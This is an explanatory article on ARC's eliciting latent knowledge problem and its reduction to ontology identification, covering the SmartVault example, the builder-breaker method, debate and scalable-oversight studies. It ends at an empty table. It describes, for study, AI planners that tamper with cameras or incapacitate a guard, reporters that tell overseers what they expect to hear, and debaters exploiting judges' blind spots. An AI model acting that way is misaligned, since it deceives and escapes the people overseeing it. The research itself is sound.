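# Eliciting latent knowledge and its reduction to ontology identification

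## The problem ARC set: making a predictive model say what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021, put the problem at the centre of its work that December with the report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report goes through a series of possible solutions and gives a case in which each would fail. After it shows that better training data does not solve the problem, nearly all the rest of the report deals with a narrower problem called ontology identification. This is the problem of working out how the concepts inside a predictive model correspond to the concepts people use.

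"Latent" refers here to facts that the people asking the questions cannot observe. A model that learns to forecast what a camera will show has to infer many facts that never appear on camera, such as who is standing behind the door, because they affect the picture later. But training rewards the model only for the forecast. Its intermediate conclusions stay inside the network as numbers that people can't read, and its users may badly need to know some of them.

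### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use one toy example throughout: the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The right combination of these can stop even very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so they train an AI to do it.

The core of that system is the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. Humans rate forecast videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and executes the one with the best predicted rating. Most of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but the owner only has to judge the outcome on video.

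That is also the weakness, because a plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that loses it behind a doctored camera feed can produce the same footage, in which case they get the same rating. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The thief doesn't have to outwit the AI, because the search favours plans whose footage people rate highly, and letting him put up the photograph is one such plan.

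More cameras would help, and so would a guard who goes in to check on the diamond. Christiano and colleagues recommend such precautions but do not want to depend on them, because a capable enough planner might defeat all the sensors together, in the worst case by incapacitating the guard and writing his report. They also think it is dangerous if an owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. They do not think we can rely on people declining to build such planners either, because if the planners work well, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy them.

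They turn to the predictor instead. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera. Its computation must have accounted for the tampering somewhere, or it would have forecast an empty pedestal. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Anybody can understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, and an owner who learned this could reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked.

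The reporter is a second output, or "head", on the same neural network as the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is going on, but it takes a question in human language and produces an answer, whereas the predictor produces a video. Adding such a head is easy. ELK is the problem of training it so that its answers match what the predictor has inferred.

### Two models of the world

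To reason about what training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works internally by doing inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. Each node carries the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these determine the probability of every possible combination of values. Inference means setting the nodes one has observed and computing the probabilities of the rest.

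Let v₁ be the first part of the video, a the action sequence, v₂ the later part of the video, and z all the other nodes in the predictor's net. Some nodes in z may stand for the voltage on a wire, others for high-level facts such as whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor computes the distribution *P*(z, v₂ | v₁, a) and outputs the part that concerns v₂. If it predicts a reassuring picture because of a robber's tampering, that tampering shows up somewhere in the distribution over z.

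The human who labels the training data has a different net, with nodes h. The human sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers *H*(h | v₁, a, v₂), and answers each question using the relevant nodes.

The direct translator is the reporter ARC wants. It reads z, the predictor's conclusions, and computes each human node as a function of them, hᵢ = fᵢ(z). Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space recording what is there. The function then searches the points for the diamond and sets the human node to the value that matches its location. The reporter answers questions using the human nodes it has filled in this way.

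The human simulator ignores z and runs the human's own inference, *H*(h | v₁, a, v₂), using only v₁, a and the forecast of v₂. Its nodes therefore hold what a person would believe after watching the video, while the direct translator's nodes hold what a person ought to believe given everything the predictor has inferred. The two reporters answer the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal as follows.

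| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond | Yes | No |

The top and bottom rows are a pair from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Their videos are identical, so a reporter that uses only videos and actions has to treat them alike.

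Nobody has a general recipe for the functions fᵢ. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so translation goes from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. The function is obvious in the diamond example, but much less so under ontology mismatch, where the predictor's variables do not map simply onto human concepts.

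### The baseline strategy

The natural first attempt is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it generalises to hard ones. A weak AI operates the vault, so human labellers can follow everything it does from the video and the actions. It may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but so clumsily that the labellers notice. They answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns from their answers. Later, when a much stronger AI runs the vault, the owner asks the reporter the same questions about plans that no human can follow.

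Christiano had described this approach some months earlier, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, using an AI that trades stocks instead of one that guards a vault. If the AI buys shares because it expects a merger, its owner would like to hear about the merger. The case for optimism is that the predictor already understands the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the simplest way to answer the training questions correctly. Christiano says that a large share of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some strategy to produce this kind of generalisation.

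If the labellers never make a mistake, the training loss, which measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels, is the same for the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator gives the true answer, which matches the label, so its loss is zero. The human simulator gives the answer a human would give after watching the video, which is how the labels were produced, so its loss is also zero. The data therefore provide no basis for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, to select one over the other. The outcome depends on the procedure's other biases, such as a bias towards simpler functions. Christiano and colleagues argue only that nothing in the strategy prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that it would.

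Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose that in one example in a thousand, tampering fools the labeller into writing that the diamond is safe. The direct translator is penalised for reporting that the diamond is gone. The human simulator avoids the penalty because it makes the same mistake as the labeller, so the data now favour the wrong reporter. Collecting ten times as many labels of the same quality would not help, because the errors would grow in proportion. Christiano and colleagues set this difficulty aside as probably manageable and assume perfect labels for most of their argument. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved formally that training is guaranteed to produce the simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, and that it can still do so even if evaluation during training is perfect.

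Any finite set of examples is compatible with endless bad rules. For example, a reporter could answer correctly until the year 2022 and say "banana" from then on. Christiano and colleagues do not count such cases, because they expect ordinary regularisation (penalties and other measures in training that favour some models over others that fit equally well) to weed them out. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows a single coherent rule that accurately describes where the labels came from. Christiano's earlier post adds that an AI whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but may need to build something new to turn its own thoughts into human language.

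If training produces the human simulator, the reporter will approve any plan whose video would convince a human, so the search may again pick plans that tamper with the camera.

### The builder-breaker game

ARC treats the argument just given as one round of a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. A round runs like this, with the baseline as the example:

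1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a way the world could be: the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead: the human simulator.
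5. The builder may contest the scenario, asking for more and more detail in the hope that it turns out to be inconsistent, or that the strategy would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the dispute in the last step, the breaker has to propose another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy that also handles the earlier counterexamples. The game could end with a strategy that nobody can break, which would then be ready for practical testing. It could also end with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

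The builder's right to contest a scenario matters. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a failure story in which an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. The story turned out to be impossible, since the simulation would have to include the AI's own computer. But he found that the same difficulty returns if the AI uses any model of the world that is alien to people, even one it has enough compute to run.

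Both sides play informally most of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who only outlines a proof because the details could be filled in on demand, and they consider it a warning sign if a vague counterexample is hard to make precise. Early in 2022 ARC opened the game to the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived all known counterexamples, which is much easier than solving the problem. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

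### The standards a solution has to meet

ARC rejects a strategy if it fails in any coherent case, however unlikely. This worst-case standard is the most contentious feature of the method. Christiano and colleagues adopt it mainly because they fear that a safety method might work on AI of roughly human ability and then break soon afterwards, for example if it relied on the AI being unable to outsmart people. The failure would be hard to study in advance, because the systems that exhibit it would not exist until the danger was close. If progress were fast, there would be little time to find a replacement.

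Christiano also thinks the worst case may be easier to work on than the typical one. It takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice. Toy examples also count as evidence, since an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work on them. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about the whole method. For ELK he put the chance at perhaps 50 per cent. By April 2022, after about nine months of work, Xu's figure was around one third. In a status report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Xu wrote that the team had mostly ruled out a simple trick and had not found anything like a core obstruction.

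The most common objection to the test case is that no real network does tidy inference in a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, and expect a trained model to mix heuristics, deduction, internal learning and much else. But they think some of its reasoning will probably resemble such inference, and that it would be strange for a reporter to work on a messy predictor and fail on a clean one. They also think messiness might only delay the problem, so that a method that works on clean nets of up to a billion parameters works on real models of up to a trillion. They tried other simple test cases, including a predictor that works by logical deduction, and found similar counterexamples. These arguments are a good reason to require that a strategy handle the simple case, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. ARC itself said that such situations "may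 or may not come up in practice".

A solution must also be competitive, meaning that it takes only a little more computation than training the same system without the safety measure. ARC calls that ordinary system the unaligned benchmark. A solution modifies the benchmark so that it can answer questions after producing its usual outputs, and also modifies how it is trained. The new system has to train with a similar amount of computation, run in similar time, and do about as well at the original task when nobody asks it anything. ARC requires this for the same reason it will not rely on people declining to build dangerous planners, which is that someone will build the unsafe vault if the safe one takes far more computation. Christiano leaves the exact overhead to experiment, but says it matters a great deal whether alignment makes a system 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. Competitiveness rules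 out some otherwise tempting answers, such as having scientists study the predictor for as many decades as they need.

The breaker also needs more than a false answer to defeat a strategy, because the predictor may not know the true one. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, and can do this by showing that the model can predict what humans would say about the relevant words in nearly any hypothetical situation. The answer must also be unambiguously wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, it is clearly wrong to say that the diamond is still there, but the case is unclear if the thief replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years. Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter says the event did not happen.

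This last condition depends on what it means for a model to know something, which Christiano and colleagues do not define. They offer informal signs of knowledge, mainly that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model predicts better because of that feature. Beyond this they rely on human judgement, because they consider the known counterexamples clear cases. That seems fair for the human simulator, which gives wrong answers about a missing diamond no matter how plain the question is or how well the predictor has understood the theft. With a subtler failure, the builder and breaker could disagree about whether the model knew the answer and have no agreed way to settle it.

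ARC also limits the goal to narrow elicitation, which means getting right answers only to questions whose answer is unambiguous in terms humans already have. The AI does not have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. Suppose Bob picks the number 7 at random, and tiny machines in his brain caused the choice by nudging a neuron. The reporter may attribute the choice to chance, because humans had no better explanation to begin with. But if the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and they make him say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be plainly false to report that he said so because he learned it in school. Christiano and colleagues think such answers may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, since people who are alive, well and free from interference can work out the harder questions later.

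The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Treating that mapping as a separate problem, ontology identification, is progress if it is easier to solve than ELK or if solving it would remove most of ELK's difficulty. On the second condition, Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. Whether it was easier than ELK, or the same problem under a new name, depends on what the eliminations removed and what they left.

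## Why better training data did not rule out the human simulator

The baseline strategy does not rule out the human simulator because all the training labels come from people who judged the video. If the data also included correctly labelled episodes in which the video misleads people, the human simulator would get these wrong, and training would favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered three strategies for producing such data, each meant to rule out the bad reporter that the previous strategy had allowed.

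### A human operator who tries to fool the observers

In the first strategy, a trusted person takes over the vault's actuators and tries to tamper with the camera in ways that other people will miss. Because this person knows what they set out to do, they can then correctly label episodes that would deceive anyone who had only the video and the list of actions.

Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer of equal ability happens to find 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anybody used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer will answer that the diamond is safe, which is an error according to the operator's label. The direct translator will answer correctly as long as the predictor detected the attack. The operator's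 advantage can be enormous. For example, a person can quickly write and encrypt a message that an equally clever observer would need exponentially long to decipher.

The bad reporter that survives simulates a more thorough person. It still uses the human Bayes net, but it does the best inference it can from the video and the actions, so it checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. It can do this because the operator built the plan from ideas already in the human net, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it.

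Perfect inference in such a net would take far too much computation, but the reporter does not need it. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability the operator used, and a reporter that uses as much computation will identify it too. If the predictor missed the attack, the direct translator also answers wrongly. The operator's labels therefore include no example on which the direct translator does better. This assumes that the reporter has enough computation for the search, which matters again for penalties on computation.

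The two reporters give different answers once a stronger AI runs the vault. The AI might use an undiscovered fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Even careful inference in the human net will not reveal this attack, so the bad reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

This reporter predicts what a human operator would say, yet no human operator could have planned the attack except by luck. Christiano and colleagues think a model might generalise this way anyway, because nothing so improbable came up in training. They add that a more realistic explanation for the attack could be worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI now chooses the actions.

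### AI assistants that improve human understanding

If people miss the attack because they don't know enough physics, they could learn more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to extend their model of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Ordinary science might be too slow to keep up with AI, so AI assistants would do much of the work. An operator who has learned the new physics can carry out the transistor attack and label it correctly. A reporter that relies on the original human net would then get those episodes wrong.

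The assistants themselves could mislead people, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants, and the answers are used to train better assistants. In recursive reward modelling, assistants help people evaluate the work of the next system. All three methods break a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can check the smallest directly.

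Christiano and colleagues say that none of these proposals is fully specified and that there may be no safe way to train such assistants. They nevertheless assume for the sake of argument that the methods work, so that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. They assume this because Christiano had already spent time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and had come to think that the most severe ones arise even if everything else goes well. The assumption also makes their objection apply more widely, since nobody can answer it by designing a better debate.

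This strategy does not rule out a reporter that does its best inference in the best human-understandable net the assistants can produce within the compute budget. Gradient descent built the predictor's net by keeping any change that improved the forecast, whereas the human-understandable net grows only through changes that people understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should produce the same knowledge with the same amount of compute.

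"Eliciting latent knowledge" uses the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape into which a protein folds. It compares the cost of training a more powerful successor with the cost of training a model that can also explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does. It considers it very plausible that training the model that can explain would cost much more. In one possible future, the best way to learn about biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know nothing about these networks except that they predict well. The assistants would then use up the budget before people had learned everything the predictor knows. As far as people and assistants could tell, the bad reporter would answer every training question correctly, but it would still miss any tampering that depended on what people had not learned.

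### Humans who adopt the best-predicting model

If gradient descent is so good at finding models of the world, people might use it to improve their own. Imitative generalization is a proposal for doing this. It considers possible changes to the human net and trains a model to predict how a person, with AI assistants, would forecast videos after making each change. It then searches for the change *c* with the highest score, which one can write as

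log *H*(c) + Σ log *H*(v₂ | v₁, a, c),

where *H* stands for the human's probabilities and the sum runs over the training videos. The first term measures how plausible people find the change before they see the data. The second measures how well they forecast after adopting it. A person then uses the improved net to operate the vault and answer questions about what happened.

Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than debate or amplification, but they again assume that it works. The search then finds the best net that the budget allows, even if scientists would have taken far longer to find it. A person using that net can label episodes that a reporter limited to the results of science could not handle.

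The hope is that the change to the person's net adds the physics of transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best net has no such variables, so the person who adopts it can predict the video very well but cannot use it to say where the diamond is, or to label anything except the observations. The net might also keep a variable called "diamond" whose meaning has changed, which would be worse if nobody noticed. Imitative generalization may therefore fail to provide labels at all, whereas with the human operator and the AI assistants, people could label every training episode but a bad reporter could match their labels.

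### The argument in numbered premises

One can write the whole argument as follows.

1. A solution may use only a little more computation than training the unaligned benchmark.
2. It can cost much more to give people the predictor's knowledge in a form they understand than to train the predictor.
3. The net that predicts best may have no variables for the things people want to ask about.
4. If people label the data with a model that lacks some of the predictor's knowledge, a reporter that does inference in that same model can fit their labels as well as the direct translator does.

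It follows that, in some possible cases, none of these ways of collecting data rules out the human simulator.

The argument works only if computation is limited, explaining takes a lot of it, and the best net loses familiar concepts. Without the limit, the assistants could keep working until people understood everything the predictor knows, if people can understand it at all. If explaining took little computation, the assistants would finish within the limit. If the best net always kept its diamond variable, imitative generalization would supply the labels. On the other hand, the worst-case standard makes the premises easy to satisfy, because they only have to hold together in one coherent case. The argument covers the strategies that Christiano and colleagues thought of, plus anything else that depends on people understanding what they label, but it does not prove that no training set could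 work.

### How strict the budget has to be

Christiano and colleagues want the extra cost to grow more slowly than the cost of the benchmark, so that it becomes a smaller share of the total as systems get larger. This premise is about competition between developers, so a group that agreed to pay ten times as much for a safe vault could ignore counterexamples in which explaining costs five times as much as predicting.

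The Alignment Research Center's later paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a looser limit. It considers a method that doubles the cost of training, an "alignment tax" of 100 per cent, and calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe. The argument still holds under that limit, because it requires only that the extra cost of explaining over predicting exceed what developers are willing to pay. The AlphaFold comparison provides neither an upper limit on that extra cost nor an estimate of it.

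### Whether explaining costs more than predicting

This premise has the least support. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is plausible. They accept that a builder could undermine their counterexample with a good argument that groups of humans doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they don't see how the builder would make that argument. Whatever method the builder suggests, the breaker can say that people would not learn the fact in question that way, and the builder can't point to a contradiction. The breaker wins this exchange because of the rules of the game, so its win is not evidence that explaining takes a lot of resources.

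The reply succeeds only if people can learn what gradient descent learns with a feasible amount of work, not just in principle. With enough time, people could carry out gradient descent with pencil and paper and in that sense learn whatever it learns, but they would end up with a list of numbers that predicts well, which they already had. The reply looks strongest for new theories of fundamental physics, where Christiano and colleagues themselves think science has an unusually good chance of beating gradient descent, because people can track how the new structures give rise to the old ones. It looks much weaker if the predictor relies on many small regularities that have no short summary.

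*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect to reach the correct verdict. For a question that a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer, the number is at most log(*s*) + 3. With logarithms to base 2, that is at most about 33 bits for a circuit of a billion gates. Human attention is therefore not the obstacle, at least in theory, although this count leaves out the computation that the debaters need to construct their arguments.

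Proving that a computation was correct can also take little work. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replaced the two debaters with a single AI that proves its answer to a much weaker verifier. Their method does not need to assume that one of two debaters is honest. It handles computations that rely on many human judgements, provided they are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. The verifier can then check a sample instead of everything.

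*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made this more efficient by letting the verifier return the AI to a saved state and ask a different question, so that the AI cannot tailor its answers to the questions it was asked before. The honest AI's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation. In a test where a simple image classifier replaced human judgement, the verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million consultations.

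These results count against the idea that convincing somebody of an answer must take far more computation than finding it. However, they apply only to a computation that somebody has already specified. For the SmartVault, that computation would have to take the predictor's conclusions and return whether the diamond is in the room. This is the function fᵢ in the direct translator, and nobody knows how to write it. A proof that the predictor ran correctly can establish that a variable has the value 0.97, but not that the variable stands for the diamond.

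Debate theory also runs into this limit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address a known weakness of debate, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so difficult that the honest opponent cannot find the false one, even if both know there is one. In their protocol, one debater, the prover, splits the question, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover then has to pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The paper proves that an honest estimator with computation comparable to a dishonest prover's can win on average. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.

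An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The main results also concern questions for which a human-checkable proof exists, whether the answer is yes or no. If the predictor expects a theft because of a million weak correlations, there may be no such proof, or the prover may be unable to find it within the budget. The protocol would then reject a true claim of tampering. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but the training set would still lack the example that separates the two reporters. The theory thus assumes that people can check an explanation with reasonable effort, and the premise of the problem calls that assumption into question.

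A small experiment found that training a model to explain its answers can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained language models on school mathematics. A model trained only to be correct solved 57.0 per cent of the test problems, while one also trained to write solutions that a weaker model could check solved 22.3 per cent. When they kept the first model and trained a separate one to rewrite its solutions in checkable form, accuracy was 56.9 per cent.

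This is encouraging for a builder, since it suggests that one can add explanation afterwards without making the original system worse. But Kim and Lee had the correct answers available for training, which the vault's owner lacks, and they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. They also note that the model with two jobs did no reasoning before it wrote its solution, which may account for part of its poor score. People already understand school mathematics, so the experiment can't show how much performance a system would lose by having to explain knowledge that nobody has.

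The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made its own conjecture, in *Competing with sampling*, that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm would run alongside training and record the structure that forms in the network. A computer could then use the resulting explanation to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time.

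If the conjecture is true, explaining is only slightly harder than predicting, but this applies only to explanations that a computer can use. These would be in a formal language and might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects trained networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. Its conjecture therefore does not contradict the premise, and in its newer research ARC tries to avoid relying on human understanding. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that ARC does not yet have a single non-trivial, fully understood example of turning a network's structure into such an explanation.

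This work has narrowed the premise since 2021. Checking an argument takes little effort, and so does proving that a well-defined computation was correct. Finding an argument expressed in human concepts may take a lot of effort, and nobody has measured how much it takes for knowledge that people lack.

### How generous the concession about debate was

Experiments show how generous Christiano and colleagues were in assuming that debate works. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges about claims on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model, but did not rise when a single AI argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while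 Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

A gain of 16 points is substantial, but it still leaves more than four labels in ten wrong. Such labels would be worse than useless for the SmartVault, since predictable errors favour the human simulator. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that even a few errors by the judge can cause a large error in what the model learns. It also describes cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

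The benefit of debate seems to depend on the judge and the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model in each pair debating and the weaker one judging. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge summarised its objections rather than checking them.

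*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) similarly argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct solution after its opponent had given a flawed one. It learned more easily to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

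None of this weakens the elimination argument, which grants that debate works. It also doesn't test whether explaining takes more work than predicting, since experts already knew the answers to the questions in Carro and colleagues' study, and programs can check the answers to the coding and logic problems. It does mean that a real attempt to label data through debate would probably fail earlier, and for more ordinary reasons, than the AlphaFold comparison suggests. Christiano and colleagues would still push debate and amplification as far as possible if they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, because better-informed labellers have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

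### Whether the best model would drop the diamond

The scoring rule of imitative generalization partly protects familiar concepts. People would find a change that removes the concept of diamonds very implausible, so the score's first term, which measures plausibility, would be low. But the score includes that term only once, while the gain from better forecasts adds up over every video in the training set. With enough data, even a small improvement per video outweighs any fixed penalty for giving up a concept.

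A builder might hope to limit the damage by using gradient descent only for well-defined subjects such as transistors, and leaving human concepts of rooms and diamonds unchanged. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but set it aside for the same reason that they will not rely on people declining to build powerful planners. Trained networks might therefore still abandon human concepts. How often they do is an empirical question, and the argument does not depend on the answer.

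The premise is also weaker than it may seem, because a net can lack a diamond variable and still contain all the information about the diamond, as the net with a node for every point in space does. A person who adopts such a net needs a way to infer the diamond's state from the other variables.

### Back to square one

Christiano and colleagues say that this brings them "back to square one". After all three strategies, a person with honest and capable AI assistants has a Bayes net that makes excellent predictions and wants to use it to answer questions about a diamond, as the vault's owner did at the start. If that person falls back on the baseline strategy, training may again produce a human simulator, this time one that does its inference in the best net that people can understand.

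Christiano and colleagues do not think the position is hopeless, and they explain why with an analogy. Suppose that our universe is a simulation, and that the aliens who run it give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the simulation's internal state into a video of us walking and talking. It might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years to discover the rules behind the code. But we would no longer have to discover them, since we could watch the program step forward and see which parts change as a person on the video crosses a room. Christiano and colleagues suggest that we could find the true correspondence between the code and everyday objects in a few years, and that once we found it, it might be obvious that it was correct.

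The analogy distinguishes the work of finding a model from the work of interpreting an existing one. The AlphaFold comparison concerns only the first, so science could be a hopelessly inefficient way to find the predictor's net but still a reasonable way to interpret it. If people could quickly recognise the true correspondence, they could use whatever let them recognise it to define a training loss for the reporter.

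More recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a reason to doubt that the aliens' finished code would be enough, and suggests we might need to see them write it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. In the worst case, a network's weights would be scrambled in this way, and studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore now plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms.

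The renderer is limited too, because it uses only what appears on the video to link the code to things we recognise. The vault's owner needs that link to hold when the video is misleading.

Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net that a breaker might propose. It is not enough for them that people would probably know it when they saw it. The procedure can be too slow to use, as long as there is good reason to believe that a team of people, or a large enough tree of debates, could carry it out given enough time.

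## Ontology identification: the problem that remained

Christiano and colleagues call a special case of ELK "ontology identification". In this case, the trained predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. For the SmartVault, this means finding the functions hᵢ = fᵢ(z) that turn the predictor's variables into the owner's.

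"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses "inference" in a broad sense. A predictor that deduces conclusions from premises in formal logic also counts as doing inference, because its deductions behave much like updates in a Bayes net and a direct translator could still read the results. The definition excludes predictors that train or design other models inside their own computation. Such an inner model may contain knowledge that a translator for the outer model would miss.

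Christiano and colleagues have no well-defined way to distinguish a predictor that learns a model of the world and does inference in it from one that does something more complicated. This makes ontology identification hard to state exactly, which is one reason they slightly prefer ELK as the official problem. But they think ontology identification may be more productive to work on, because ELK probably brings in many other difficulties.

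The definition assumes that a correspondence exists. Friedl and colleagues make a similar assumption, and ask what an honest answer would be if a question were about a variable that maps to nothing in the AI's model.

### How the two sets of concepts can differ

The standard example of ontology mismatch is a predictor that models the world at a lower level than people do. People might think in terms of solid bodies, simple fluids and other things they don't quite understand, while the predictor represents atoms and empty space. Or physicists might use today's theory of particles while the predictor uses a model based on vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful for thinking about the problem but don't expect them to arise. If one did, they think a suitable penalty in training could probably single out the right translation fairly easily.

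A predictor might also work at a higher level, with abstractions that people lack. It could forecast the future of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. It should still be good at forecasting what individuals say. Training might therefore produce a reporter that, when asked what a particular person wants, gives the answer people would expect to hear instead of working out what the principles imply about that person.

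Christiano and colleagues worry most, by far, about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are neither lower-level nor higher-level versions of human ones. People might not recognise them as abstractions at all. The predictor might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. Part of the researchers' worry is that such a model is hard to describe, because people may lack the language for it even though it reflects reality well.

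Christiano and colleagues drew their main evidence from the large language models of 2021. People who looked inside these models recognised some of the structures and computations but could not understand many others. The obscure parts may have been familiar concepts that nobody had decoded yet, or alien ways of thinking with no short explanation. Models might also become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. Christiano and colleagues find the optimistic possibility plausible too, but say they don't know enough to be confident of it. That uncertainty is enough under the worst-case standard, but it provides no estimate of how often messy mismatches occur.

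Because nobody can write down a messy mismatch in detail, the most detailed example in "Eliciting latent knowledge" is of a lower-level mismatch, which the report describes as unlikely.

### A universe made of cells

The example uses John Conway's Game of Life, which is played out on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules produce patterns that stay still, flicker or travel across the grid. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who live in a universe that consists only of such a grid.

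These people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, not individual cells. From changes in these counts they infer objects, much as we infer an apple from a round, shiny patch of red. Their model of the world is a short list of objects with typical sizes, behaviours and origins. It includes two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for anything that confuses them.

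| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
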